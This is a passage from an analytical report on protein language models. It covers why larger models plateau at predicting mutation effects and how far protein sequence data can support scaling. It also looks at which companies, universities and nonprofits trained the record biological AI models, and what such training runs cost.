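| ESM-2 | 650M and 3B | 15B |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3B | 10B and 100B |
| ProGen3 | 1B and 3B | 10B and 46B |

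So the ProGen3 model that generates the widest variety of proteins is worse than its smaller siblings at ranking mutations.

Because performance plateaus this early, a model can do well with very little training compute. *No Generation without Representation* (Eris, 2026) describes Proust, a 309-million-parameter model trained in 40 hours of chip time. Proust scored 0.390 on ProteinGym's single-letter changes, competitive with models that used 50 to 200 times as much compute. The short formula gives about 6e19 FLOP for its training, less than a thousandth of the 1e23 threshold in the 2023 executive order.

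Nathan Frey and colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech trained a model in 24 GPU-hours. According to Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training*, it predicted fitness about as well as a 3-billion-parameter ESM model that took more than 15,000 times as many GPU-hours to train. The reduction in FLOP was probably much smaller. If the larger model was the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, its training averaged only about 4% of an A100's peak speed (1.7e22 FLOP over 360,000 GPU-hours), so its developers must have used slower chips or used them inefficiently. Even so, a single A100 running at peak speed for 24 hours could perform only about 2.7e19 FLOP, some 600 times less than ESM-2 used.

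*Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) reports that a model with 35 million parameters reached a perplexity comparable to those of ESM-2 15B and xTrimoPGLM-100B. I would hesitate to conclude that the models are equally capable, because perplexity depends heavily on which proteins are in the test.

### Why the results differ between tasks

Hou and colleagues trace the decline to the way researchers turn a language model into a mutation predictor. The usual score compares two probabilities:

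score = log p(mutant) − log p(original)

A score near zero suggests a harmless change, and a very negative one suggests damage. Suppose a model gives the original amino acid at some position a probability of 30%. A substitute with a probability of 10% then scores −1.1, and one with 0.1% scores −5.7. If the model instead gives the original a probability of 99.9%, the nineteen substitutes share the remaining 0.1%, and each scores below −6.9. When this happens along the whole protein, the scores no longer show which positions can tolerate a change.

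Larger models have a lower loss because they give natural sequences higher probabilities, so they have this problem more often. Hou and colleagues show this with PTEN, a well-studied human protein in which about 20% of mutations are harmful. Predictions from the 150-million-parameter version of ESM-2 had a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth. The correlations for the smallest version, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion, were both below 0.3. The smallest rated nearly all mutations as harmless, while the largest rated most as harmful.

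Across 154 experiments, models did best when they gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 30%. Near that level, all sizes of ESM-2 performed about equally well. Correcting the overconfidence might therefore stop large models from doing worse, but these results give no evidence that it would make them better than medium-sized ones.

Other tasks use the models differently. ESMFold2 uses ESMC's internal representation of a protein and never compares the probabilities of two amino acids. A model that generates proteins benefits from information about many protein families, including rare ones, and a larger model can store more of it. Training on laboratory data teaches the model to predict the measurements themselves, which would explain why the largest ProGen3 improved so much. But the largest model isn't always best when a trained predictor is added. According to arogozhnikov,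 VespaG, a small predictor trained on ESM-2's internal representations to match statistics calculated from alignments, performs best with the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2.

ProteinGym's headline score can also hide a model's improvement at one type of prediction. Carlin, a blogger on protein engineering, objects that the score averages experiments on very different things, such as binding, reaction speed and cell growth.

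### How far the sequence data can stretch

A larger model also needs more data. The 2024 estimate of 1.4 trillion tokens for all known proteins rests on a count by Epoch AI of about 7 billion sequences, at 200 amino acids each. The rule of thumb for text models is 20 tokens per parameter, so this stock would be enough for

1.4e12 / 20 = 7e10, or 70 billion parameters

6 × 7e10 × 1.4e12 ≈ 6e23 FLOP

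By this calculation, xTrimoPGLM-100B had already reached the limit in 2023. New data would raise the limit only slowly. Under the rule, parameters grow in proportion to tokens, so the limit rises with the square of the data. Epoch AI found that MGnify, a large database of proteins from environmental samples, grew by 20% in a year. If all protein data grew at that rate, the limit would rise by 44% a year, while compute for protein language models has recently grown 3.7-fold a year.

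The rule may not suit proteins, which have an alphabet of only twenty letters. A model trained to fill in missing amino acids also gets a new exercise from an old sequence whenever its developers hide different ones. The scaling laws from Cheng and colleagues let us redo the calculation. The table also includes a smaller stock of 600 billion tokens, their minimum estimate for a combination of large databases after grouping sequences that are at least 90% alike.

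| Rule for matching size to data | Limit with 1.4 trillion tokens | Limit with 600 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text rule, 20 tokens per parameter | 70B parameters, 6e23 FLOP | 30B parameters, 1.1e23 FLOP |
| Protein law, predicting the next amino acid | 75B parameters, 7e23 FLOP | 23B parameters, 9e22 FLOP |
| Protein law, filling gaps | 3,100B parameters, 2.5e25 FLOP | 180B parameters, 6e23 FLOP |

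For models that predict the next amino acid, the protein law agrees closely with the text rule. For gap-filling models, it allows about forty times as much compute as the text rule. The estimate for gap-filling models is very uncertain because the experiments stopped at 1e21 FLOP and the calculation extrapolates to more than ten thousand times that amount. If the best number of tokens grew with compute to the power of 0.30 above 1e21 FLOP, instead of the measured 0.23, the limit would drop to about 2e24 FLOP.

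ESMC was a gap-filling model too, but Biohub used its compute very differently. Under the scaling law, the optimal allocation for 2.4e23 FLOP is about 85 billion parameters and 480 billion tokens. Biohub used 6 billion parameters and 6.2 trillion tokens, more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. Cheng and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about five passes through their data and compared it with the 10.7-billion-parameter model, which had used the same compute on about 1.4 passes. Their perplexities were almost the same, at 10.33 and 10.21. A developer can apparently choose a much smaller model with very little loss in performance, which makes Biohub's choice less puzzling.

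Repeating training data can help, up to a point. Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter gap-filling model on 200 billion tokens from a database of only 15 billion, or about 13 passes. The model overfitted, memorizing its training data and doing worse on new proteins. ESMC went through its 2.8 billion sequences about 11 times, assuming 200 amino acids each, and kept improving, probably because it had over 90 distinct tokens per parameter, compared with five for the model that overfitted.

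When Epoch AI made its count, the known stock of protein data was nearly ten times what the largest runs had used. ProGen3's newer training set has 1.1 trillion tokens, close to Epoch AI's total for all known proteins, but it has only 3.4 billion sequences, about half of Epoch AI's 7 billion. Its proteins are full-length and average about 320 amino acids. If all 7 billion were that long, the stock would be 2.3 trillion tokens and the text rule would allow about 1.5e24 FLOP. The true average is probably lower, because environmental databases contain many fragments.

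DNA offers far more data. Evo 2 and EDEN each trained on more than 9 trillion tokens. If those tokens were all distinct, they would support about 2.6e25 FLOP of training compute under the text rule. But much of that DNA does not code for proteins, and Evo 2's ranking on ProteinGym suggests that the extra tokens do little to improve predictions of how mutations affect proteins.

Predicted structures are another source of training data. The Protein Data Bank held about 213,000 experimentally determined structures when Epoch AI counted them, while AlphaFold's database held 214 million predictions. Biohub's new atlas has 1.1 billion. Using predictions gives a model at least a thousand times as many examples, but the model may learn the errors of the one that made them. Private data, such as the data covered by Pfizer's agreements with Boltz, could also add to the supply.

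### Data or compute

For predicting mutation effects, the experiments support Epoch AI's February 2026 conclusion that data limits biological AI more than compute does, but mainly because of the data's quality. If a shortage of sequences had caused the plateau, models with much more data should have avoided it. ESM-2 made about 45 passes through a small database, so its 15-billion-parameter version may have had too little data. But performance also declined in the xTrimoPGLM and ProGen3 families, even though xTrimoPGLM-100B had about 200 billion distinct amino acids to learn from and ProGen3 had over a trillion.

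Better data has improved protein models in cases where adding parameters did not. Without laboratory measurements, the largest ProGen3 model did worse than smaller versions, but adding the measurements doubled its correlation with fitness. AMPLIFY, a family of small models described in *Protein Language Models*, achieved a lower perplexity than ESM-2 at less cost, and arogozhnikov notes that its biggest gains coincided with large clean-ups of the UniProt database. He adds that in a separate experiment on one protein family, a set of laboratory measurements helped as much as a decade of newly collected sequences.

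Training on more protein sequences still helps somewhat. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* trained models on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. It found no sign that predictions of protein function had stopped improving, although the sequences added in some years made the predictions worse.

Epoch AI's conclusion fits structure prediction less well. ESMC's accuracy kept rising with compute up to 2.4e23 FLOP, with no sign of leveling off. Biohub could only go that far because it had about 56 times as many sequences as ESM-2's developers (Neurohive, *ESM Cambrian*), so data and compute both mattered. The largest ESMC used about a ninth of the compute of Evo 2, and a company willing to spend more could continue that trend to get better structures and perhaps better drug candidates. If it wanted better predictions of mutations' effects,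 it should probably spend the money on laboratory measurements instead.

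## Who builds the largest and most notable models

Universities publish most biological models, but companies have taken part in every training run that has set a compute record since about 2020. Most of these runs were partnerships, and the companies often supplied the chips. Since 2025, nonprofit institutes have also been among the leaders in biological models, but not in language models.

### Epoch AI's census of published models

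The broadest count is Epoch AI's February 2026 census, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which found 1,196 models in about 34,000 candidate papers. It covers nine kinds of model, including tools for protein engineering and vaccine design, and AI agents that do biology research. The papers came from two large academic indexes and a chemistry preprint server.

A small language model, GPT-5-mini, then labeled each paper yes, no or maybe based on its title and abstract. Epoch AI kept the maybes because missing a relevant paper would be worse than checking an irrelevant one. After a second filter based on the full text, another language model extracted details such as each model's size and developer. A paper that presented a model in several official sizes could add several entries.

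Epoch AI marked 72 of the models as notable, and a researcher checked their records by hand. A model had to meet only one of these criteria:

- its paper appeared in *Nature* or *Science*
- its paper had more than 100 citations
- its code had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site
- its creators were noteworthy in biology, AI or a related field
- Epoch AI considered it notable for some other reason

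Universities produced the vast majority of all the models, followed by research institutes and then corporations. Corporations made up a much larger share of the developers of notable models. Epoch AI concludes that the most impactful and visible models tend to come from industry.

### How much the notable models can tell us

The notability criteria partly produce that result, because a model can qualify on its developer's reputation. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the data, and its instructions to that model list organizations that count as notable creators, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Profluent, and universities such as Harvard and Stanford. An ordinary model from one of these could qualify immediately, while an equally good one from a less famous university would need citations or stars. Epoch AI took its citation counts on 2 February 2026, so a model released in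 late 2025 had little time to reach 100 citations.

The notable models also include general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Companies build nearly all of these, which is little evidence of who builds models of proteins or DNA. Epoch AI's text doesn't include the number of general-purpose language models, but its percentages for safeguards are consistent with 22 (21 of 22 rounds to the reported 95%). If so, at least 50 of the 72 notable models are of other kinds.

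The text doesn't give a number for company models either. The table shows how removing the language models would change the companies' share, assuming all 22 are notable and come from companies.

| Company models among the 72 | Share of all notable models | Share without the 22 language models |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 50% | 28% |
| 43 | 60% | 42% |
| 48 | 67% | 52% |
| 54 | 75% | 64% |

Companies built most of the notable biological models only if they built at least 48 of the 72. They may well have, but the phrase "far more prominent" is too vague to confirm it.

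The finding about universities is firmer, at least for published models. Epoch AI knows the developer's institution for 865 of the 1,196 models, or 72%. If universities built at least 70% of those, they built a majority of all the models in the database, even if they built none of the other 331. The larger gap is companies' unpublished models. Any count based on papers misses them, so the census probably overstates the universities' share.

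Counting developers also hides how much university work depends on company models. Developers made 253 of the models in the census by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further for a particular task. Of these, 58 started from Meta's ESM-2 and another 7 from DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, so at least a quarter of the fine-tuned models began with a company's work. A university group that adapts ESM-2 counts as the developer of the new model, although Meta did most of the training. Developers have fine-tuned academic models less often. ProtBERT, from a project led by the Technical University of Munich, was the base for 15.

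The census can't show whether leading models are moving into companies, because it is a single snapshot of releases since September 2024. The record-setting training runs go back further.

### Who trained the record models

In its older biology dataset, Epoch AI classifies developers by where a paper's authors work. It counts a model as a collaboration between industry and academia if at least 30% of the authors come from each. For example, a model from a paper with eight academics and two company scientists would count as academic, but one with seven academics and three company scientists would count as a collaboration. The classification doesn't reflect who supplied the chips, so the table below also lists the main partners.

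| Model | Lead developer | Main partners | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtT5-XXL (2020) | Technical University of Munich | Google, NVIDIA | mixed, led by a university |
| ESM-2 (2022) | Meta | none | company |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Tsinghua University and BioMap | Zhipu.AI (computing) | mixed |
| ESM3 (2024) | EvolutionaryScale | none | company |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Arc Institute | NVIDIA, three universities | mixed, led by a nonprofit |
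| EDEN (2026, close to the record) | Basecamp Research | NVIDIA, Microsoft, University of Pennsylvania | mixed, led by a company |

EDEN, the most recent of these, comes from the British company Basecamp Research, which spent five years collecting DNA at more than 150 sites in 28 countries, according to its announcement *Basecamp Research launches world-first AI models for programmable gene insertion* (AAP). The company trained the largest EDEN model on 1,008 NVIDIA chips. *UK startup turns planetary biodiversity into AI generated drug candidates* (The Decoder) lists its partners.

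No university set a record without a company's help. The lead developer was a university in 2020, a company in 2022 and a nonprofit in 2025, so the table doesn't show leadership passing steadily from universities to companies. By 2020, Meta had already trained ESM-1b, one of the largest protein models of its time.

Industry's share of the records depends heavily on how one counts partnerships. Companies on their own built two of the five models that held or probably held the record, or 40%, but all five had some company involvement. With so few models, one more record would change the 40% figure substantially.

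NVIDIA is the company most consistently involved in these models. Its researchers coauthored the ProtT5-XXL paper, and it was a partner on Evo 2 and EDEN. It also invested in EvolutionaryScale and made the chips used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B.

### ESM: from Meta to a nonprofit

The ESM models began at Meta. Large layoffs and cuts to research programs at the company in 2023 affected the protein team. Alex Rives and other former Meta researchers founded EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in seed funding, according to pharmaphorum's *EvolutionaryScale emerges with $142m for AI drug discovery*. Amazon and NVIDIA's venture capital arm were among the investors. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in 2024.

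EvolutionaryScale's team then left industry for Biohub, a nonprofit research organization, which announced the move in November 2025 and named Rives head of science (Biohub, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had earlier let the team go, founded Biohub with Priscilla Chan. Biohub also planned to expand its computing tenfold, to 10,000 GPUs (the chips used to train AI models), by 2028.

Biohub made ESMC and ESMFold2 freely available in May 2026. ESMC is hard to assign to one type of institution because its developers still worked for EvolutionaryScale when they first described it. A company therefore probably paid for much of the training, and a nonprofit decided how to release the model.

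Biohub, a nonprofit, acquired the company EvolutionaryScale. NTI lists the acquisition among the moves that could shift innovation from academia toward industry, although it moved the team from a company to a nonprofit. Because Biohub has far more computing power than most universities, the acquisition supports the weaker claim that frontier work is concentrating in a few wealthy institutions.

### Evo 2: a nonprofit on a company's chips

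The Arc Institute, which led Evo 2, is an independent nonprofit in California with close ties to nearby universities. Evo 2's two senior authors hold posts at both Arc and a university, Patrick Hsu at Berkeley and Brian Hie at Stanford. *Evo 2* (2026) also lists as collaborators the University of Washington and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

Much of the computing came from industry. Training took several months on 2,048 NVIDIA H100 chips in NVIDIA's cloud service, which ran on Amazon's infrastructure. NVIDIA says Arc had access to this system through their partnership. NVIDIA's researchers and engineers also worked on the project, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spent part of a sabbatical helping to design a network that could handle such long stretches of DNA, according to the Arc Institute.

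Arc published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. By March 2026, users had downloaded the Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. NVIDIA also distributes Evo 2 through its own biology software, which companies can use to fine-tune the model on private data.

Evo 2 is good evidence that a nonprofit can direct a record training run and give away the results. It is much weaker evidence that a nonprofit can do so without a large technology company, because NVIDIA supplied the chips and Arc would otherwise have had to find a similar cluster elsewhere.

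### AlphaFold: from published research to a private product

AlphaFold has always belonged to a company. Its developer, DeepMind, was bought by Google in 2014, several years before the first AlphaFold. In 2021, DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 and a public database of predicted structures. That same year, Google's parent company, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic Labs to apply this kind of AI to drug discovery. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, also became chief executive of Isomorphic Labs.

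DeepMind and Isomorphic developed AlphaFold 3 together. When they published it in May 2024, outside scientists could use it only through a website that limited what they could do. They released the code that November and made the weights available on request for academic use. Isomorphic has not released its newest system, a drug design engine called IsoDDE. NTI reports that Isomorphic attributes the system's large performance gains to private data and methods.

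AlphaFold therefore moved within one corporation, from a research laboratory toward a drug business, and outsiders lost access. A database that counts developers would record no change, since the developer was a company throughout. The change still matters a great deal to anyone trying to oversee these models, because researchers could examine AlphaFold 2 directly but know about IsoDDE mainly from what Isomorphic chooses to publish. Nabla, which designs antibodies, also gives outsiders no access to its latest models.

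### University models that kept up, and one that left

Universities remain strong in specialized protein models, which need much less training compute. The best example is RFdiffusion, a series of models for designing new proteins from the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, whose director, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. RFdiffusion3, which the institute released as open source in December 2025, does work that previously took several models and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor.

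In October 2026 the institute and NVIDIA released the next version, RFD4-Proteina, an open-source model that combines the RFdiffusion series with NVIDIA's own protein-design models. The university's announcement, *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (UW Medicine, 2026), reports success rates five to ten times those of earlier models on computational tests. *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model* (Stiffler, 2026) describes RFD4-Proteina as the first model the two have developed together. Three doctoral students at the university and a visiting student from Oxford led the institute's side of the work.

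The computing came from a charitable foundation set up by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design receives AI computing power* (2026) puts the grant at nearly 7 million hours of GPU time. That would keep a cluster as large as Evo 2's busy for about 140 days:

7,000,000 hours / (2,048 chips × 24 hours) ≈ 142 days

The institute will presumably spread this over many projects, but the grant gives a university group computing on the scale of a record training run, at least for a while. It also makes the group dependent on a donor whose fortune comes from selling the chips.

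Boltz is the clearest case of a university project becoming a company. Researchers at MIT developed and openly released the first models, which predict the structures of molecules and how they bind to one another. The models matched AlphaFold 3 on important tasks and reached about 100,000 scientists, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026).

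The founders then left the university and set up Boltz as a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. In *Science at the speed of inference*, on the website of a16z, one of their investors, they argue that academic code releases aren't enough and that scientists need products and an organization to maintain them. TechRepublic's *Boltz Bags $28M Funding and Pfizer Partnership for Biomolecular AI Boost* reported that the company announced $28 million in seed funding in January 2026, together with its Pfizer agreement.

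By November Boltz had moved to London and raised another $110 million. It employed 40 AI researchers there, according to Tech.eu's *London-based Boltz raises $110M Series A* (2026). It now sells access to proprietary models, and six of the world's twenty largest drug companies pay for its platform. Nexithon Technologies points out that Boltz has published its growth in usage but not its revenue, so the size of the business is hard to tell.

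Boltz-2, one of the open models, was still widely used in spring 2026, but scientists who want the newest version now have to go through a company. The company's founders left MIT mostly for reasons other than the cost of a huge training run, so a model can move into industry even if its training compute stays modest.

### Comparison with AI as a whole

Industry took over much more completely in AI generally than in biology. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry, up from about 60% in 2023. Universities remained the main source of highly cited research.

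These figures aren't directly comparable, because one study counted the largest models and the other counted notable ones. The five record models in biology are also too few for a precise comparison. In both fields, though, universities produce a great deal of research, while companies are much more prominent among the best-known models.

Universities built most of the largest AI models in 2010 but later lost that position. They had less of a lead to lose in protein models, because Meta and DeepMind were already among the leaders by 2020, when the field began to attract wide attention. Since then, development of ESM has moved out of industry, while development of Boltz has moved into it.

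Nonprofits also play a much larger role in biological AI than in language modeling. Arc led the largest known biological training run, and Biohub now employs the team behind the most widely adapted protein language model. No nonprofit holds a similar position among the developers of today's leading language models.

Nonprofits may not keep their lead. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, much of it for computing. Biohub has less reason to do the same while its founders are willing to fund it. If Biohub reaches 10,000 GPUs by 2028, it will have nearly five times as many as Arc used to train Evo 2.

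## Why rising compute favours companies, and what works against it

One reason to expect companies to take over is that fewer organizations can pay for larger training runs. Large runs also need about a thousand or more chips working together, and engineers to keep them running. Companies often hold private data that universities cannot get, and they can recover their costs by selling the results. Universities would then train smaller models or adapt the ones that companies release.

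Renting the chips for a 1e24 FLOP training run costs about $2 million at October 2026 prices, which is too much for an ordinary research grant but affordable for a well-funded institute. Cost alone therefore doesn't yet restrict leading biological models to companies, and whether companies dominate depends largely on their other advantages.

### The precedent in machine learning

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes how high-compute research across AI had long been moving from universities to industry. At the time, the largest freely downloadable language models were 10 to 100 times smaller than industry's own.

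*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured the shift from universities to industry using 650 notable models. It classed a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter among models of its time. University labs built about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers built about 81%.

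Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to funding, engineering expertise and access to computing clusters. They add that university research is more varied and often doesn't need much compute, so some of the gap reflects what academics choose to study.

In an analysis of 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, a 10% rise in compute-related terms in a subfield's abstracts went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. In language modeling the fall was 2.76%. This correlation doesn't show that rising compute pushes academics out, because a subfield with obvious commercial uses could attract both companies and large computers.

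Partnerships between universities and companies have produced about 20% of large-scale models since 2012, and Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that they helped bring about industry's dominance. If so, the partnerships behind most of biology's compute records could be an early stage of the same process. But any such shift has been slow so far, since a university led one of these partnerships in 2020 and a nonprofit led another in 2025.

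The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabeled data) from an academically led team was also in biology. ProtT5-XXL, the protein language model from Munich, used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, but its training used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model.

### The argument as people make it for biology

NTI makes the most direct case that biology will follow. It expects investment by large AI companies to speed up progress and possibly "shift innovation from academia toward industry". Its reasons are commercial opportunity and private data, and compute plays little part in its argument. NTI argues that if the most important data are private, advanced capabilities could become concentrated among well-resourced companies.

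David Baker of the Institute for Protein Design has argued that compute gives companies an advantage over academics. In 2024 his institute won time on the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that gives academics access to large computers. "It's hard for academics to keep up with industry," he told *Science*, according to the institute's *IPD scientists will pilot new National AI Research Resource* (2024).

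An August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *we need more empirical research on biological ai model*, says that experts suspect a lack of data holds biological models back more than a lack of compute does. One commenter disagreed, seeing a "massive compute bottleneck" for both biological and general models.

### What a run of 1e24 FLOP costs

The hardware method for estimating training compute also works in reverse, giving the chip time that a run of known size needs.

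NVIDIA's H100, the chip that trained Evo 2, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, the middle of Epoch AI's typical range, the calculation is

1e24 / (9.89e14 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds per hour) ≈ 702,000 chip-hours

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

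| Utilization | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 562,000 | $1.5 million | $2.0 million |
| 40% | 702,000 | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| 30% | 936,000 | $2.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 18% (as implied for xTrimoPGLM-100B) | 1,560,000 | $4.3 million | $5.5 million |

Epoch AI puts the cost of such a run in the "high millions of dollars", several times the $1.9 million in the table. It mentions the figure only in passing, so it is hard to tell what the figure includes, but the difference has several likely causes.

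Developers pay for more chip time than the final calculation needs. At 40% utilization, Evo 2's 2.2e24 FLOP would have taken its 2,048 chips about a month, but training took several months. If it took three, that comes to about 4.5 million available chip-hours, worth $12 million at the October 2026 price, or $5.6 million for every 1e24 FLOP. Some of the extra time probably went into the additional computation that long DNA sequences require, which the 2.2e24 figure leaves out.

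Experiments and staff add more. Suppose a developer spends as much compute on trial runs as on the final one, and employs ten engineers for a year at $350,000 each. The total is then

$1.9 million + $1.9 million + $3.5 million = $7.3 million

These are only illustrative assumptions, but they show that "high millions" is reasonable for a whole project.

Prices have also changed. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average H100 price of $6.62 an hour for the second half of 2023. At that price, the 702,000 chip-hours would have cost $4.6 million.

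The rental calculation also makes a very large secret run somewhat more plausible. Ninefold growth would have required an undisclosed model trained with 2e25 FLOP. Renting the chips alone would have cost about $51 million at the early-2025 price of $3.60 per chip-hour, well below the $100 million or more that Epoch AI's figure implies.

### What universities can afford

Typical grants for computing equipment are much smaller. NIH's *GPU-accelerated high-performance computing to supercharge foundational deep learning method development* (2024) records a $240,509 award from the US National Institutes of Health to a protein-structure lab at Virginia Tech. NIH's *Equipment Supplement* (2024) records $193,104 for a protein-design lab at the University of California, San Francisco. If spent entirely on H100 rental at $2.74 an hour, these awards would buy about 1.2e23 and 1.0e23 FLOP, roughly an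 eighth and a tenth of the run in the example. Either would be enough to train a model at about the 1e23 FLOP reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order.

A large grant can pay for more computing. In March 2026 the Washington Research Foundation gave Baker's institute $7 million over several years, according to Indian Pharma Post's *$7 million grant to UW Institute for protein design* (2026). That would be enough to rent the chips for three or four runs of 1e24 FLOP, but the institute has to spend it on designing enzymes and other proteins.

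The best data on academic access to chips come from machine learning in general. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware, and around 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. These figures are five years old and may not hold for biology labs.

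Buyers with enough money still can't always get chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that in early 2026, half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or similar chips had sold out. A training run of 1e24 FLOP would take about 15 months on 64 H100s, and finishing it in one month would require nearly 1,000.

Large AI companies avoid this problem by booking chips far ahead. SemiAnalysis describes four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips, and says that AI companies are also renewing leases on older chips, which keeps those off the market. *The finances of AI*, from Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $1.9 million in about 25 minutes. A company like Anthropic could therefore fit a record biological run into its ordinary operations,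 whereas a university has to raise special funding for one.

### Engineers, private data and revenue

Developers using a large cluster have to split a model across many chips and fix hardware failures during training, which requires dedicated specialists. Doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, so few universities have this expertise.

Universities can get engineering help through partnerships with companies. The Institute for Protein Design's *Custom computing for the next generation of protein design* (2026) describes work with NVIDIA to speed up the institute's design tools. Their joint model, RFD4-Proteina, generates candidate proteins five to ten times faster than earlier models, according to UW Medicine. The university got this help without giving up open release, though NVIDIA also benefits when more scientists have a reason to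 use its chips.

Companies can also buy the expertise. In April 2026, Anthropic acquired Coefficient Bio, a drug discovery start-up, for a reported $400 million. That much money would rent the chips for about 200 training runs of 1e24 FLOP. Anthropic was presumably paying for the start-up's people and technology, which would have been much harder to obtain than compute.

Private data may be companies' most durable advantage. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) identify a shortage of functional data (measurements of what a biological molecule does) as a current barrier to better models. Sequences and structures are much easier to find in public databases. Drug companies produce functional data in the course of their work and have little reason to publish them.

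Isomorphic's IsoDDE and Boltz's models for Pfizer both use private data. NTI cites the OpenFold consortium, which released all of its training data, as an exception to the trend.

Private data could move the best models into companies even if compute stopped growing. With ProGen3, laboratory measurements improved predictions where extra parameters had not. A company with good measurements might therefore lead in a useful task with a fairly small training run, and that lead would not show up in compute records.

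Expected revenue links these advantages. A drug company can justify an expensive model if it might lead to one successful drug, and Boltz can charge several drug companies for the same model. A university seldom earns much from a model it gives away, so it needs a new grant for each larger one. US cuts to research funding make those grants harder to get. NTI reports that some academic labs can continue existing work but cannot start anything new.

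### Cheaper computing and better algorithms

Costs can also fall, which is why Halstead expects more developers to enter the field. Each FLOP gets cheaper and, separately, better algorithms or data reduce the number of FLOP a model needs to do the same thing.

Chip prices did fall until late 2025. SemiAnalysis' figures for one-year H100 contracts imply that the typical price fell from about $2.98 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Demand from AI companies then pushed the price up to $2.35 by March 2026.

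Short-term prices have also been rising. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that one H100 rental price had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28 in September. NVIDIA's newer B200 cost $6.75, about 2.1 times as much, but its peak speed was roughly 2.3 times as high, so switching to it would have cut the price of a FLOP by only about 10%.

The rate of algorithmic progress in biology is much less certain. Proust competed with models that used far more compute, but only at ranking mutations. The smallest ESMC model took more compute to train than the ESM-2 model it matches.

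Suppose a university lab can spend $200,000 on a training run, about the size of the two NIH awards. The time until it can afford a capability that takes 1e24 FLOP today is

years = log(current cost / budget) / log(h × a)

Each year, the price of a FLOP falls by a factor of *h* and the required compute falls by a factor of *a*. The current cost is $1.9 million for 1e24 FLOP and $19 million for 1e25. The values of *a* are illustrative.

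| Price of a FLOP falls by (*h*) | Compute needed falls by (*a*) | Years for a 1e24 FLOP capability | Years for a 1e25 FLOP capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times a year | no change | 8.6 | 17.4 |
| no change | 1.5 times a year | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 1.3 times a year | 1.5 times a year | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 1.3 times a year | 3 times a year | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The wait for the smaller run ranges from under two years to almost nine, and could be longer if chip prices keep rising. The calculation covers only chip rental. The costs of engineers and laboratory measurements won't fall at the same rate, so a university may be able to afford the compute well before it can reproduce the model.

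### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets a group skip most of the wait if someone has released a suitable model. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's census were made by fine-tuning.

The savings are enormous. Take the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and train it further on 100,000 proteins of 200 amino acids each, going through them ten times:

6 × 6.5e8 × 100,000 × 200 × 10 ≈ 7.8e17 FLOP

One H100 at 40% utilization could do this in about half an hour, for around $1.50. Collecting the 100,000 labeled proteins would cost far more.

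A university that fine-tunes a model still depends on whoever trained the original. Epoch AI found that only about 23% of models have open weights, though 58% have open code for running them. Besiroglu and colleagues list reasons for companies to keep releasing models: outsiders find errors and improve the models, new employees already know the software, and the company may sell a related product. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips. A drug company that hopes to profit from the molecules its model designs has much less to gain from giving the model to competitors.

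### Philanthropic and public support

Philanthropy has already given one university group a large amount of compute. Jensen and Lori Huang's foundation granted the Institute for Protein Design nearly 7 million GPU-hours, which would be worth about $19 million at the October price for H100s. If the chips are H100s running at 40% utilization, they could perform about 1e25 FLOP in that time, more than four times Evo 2's training compute.

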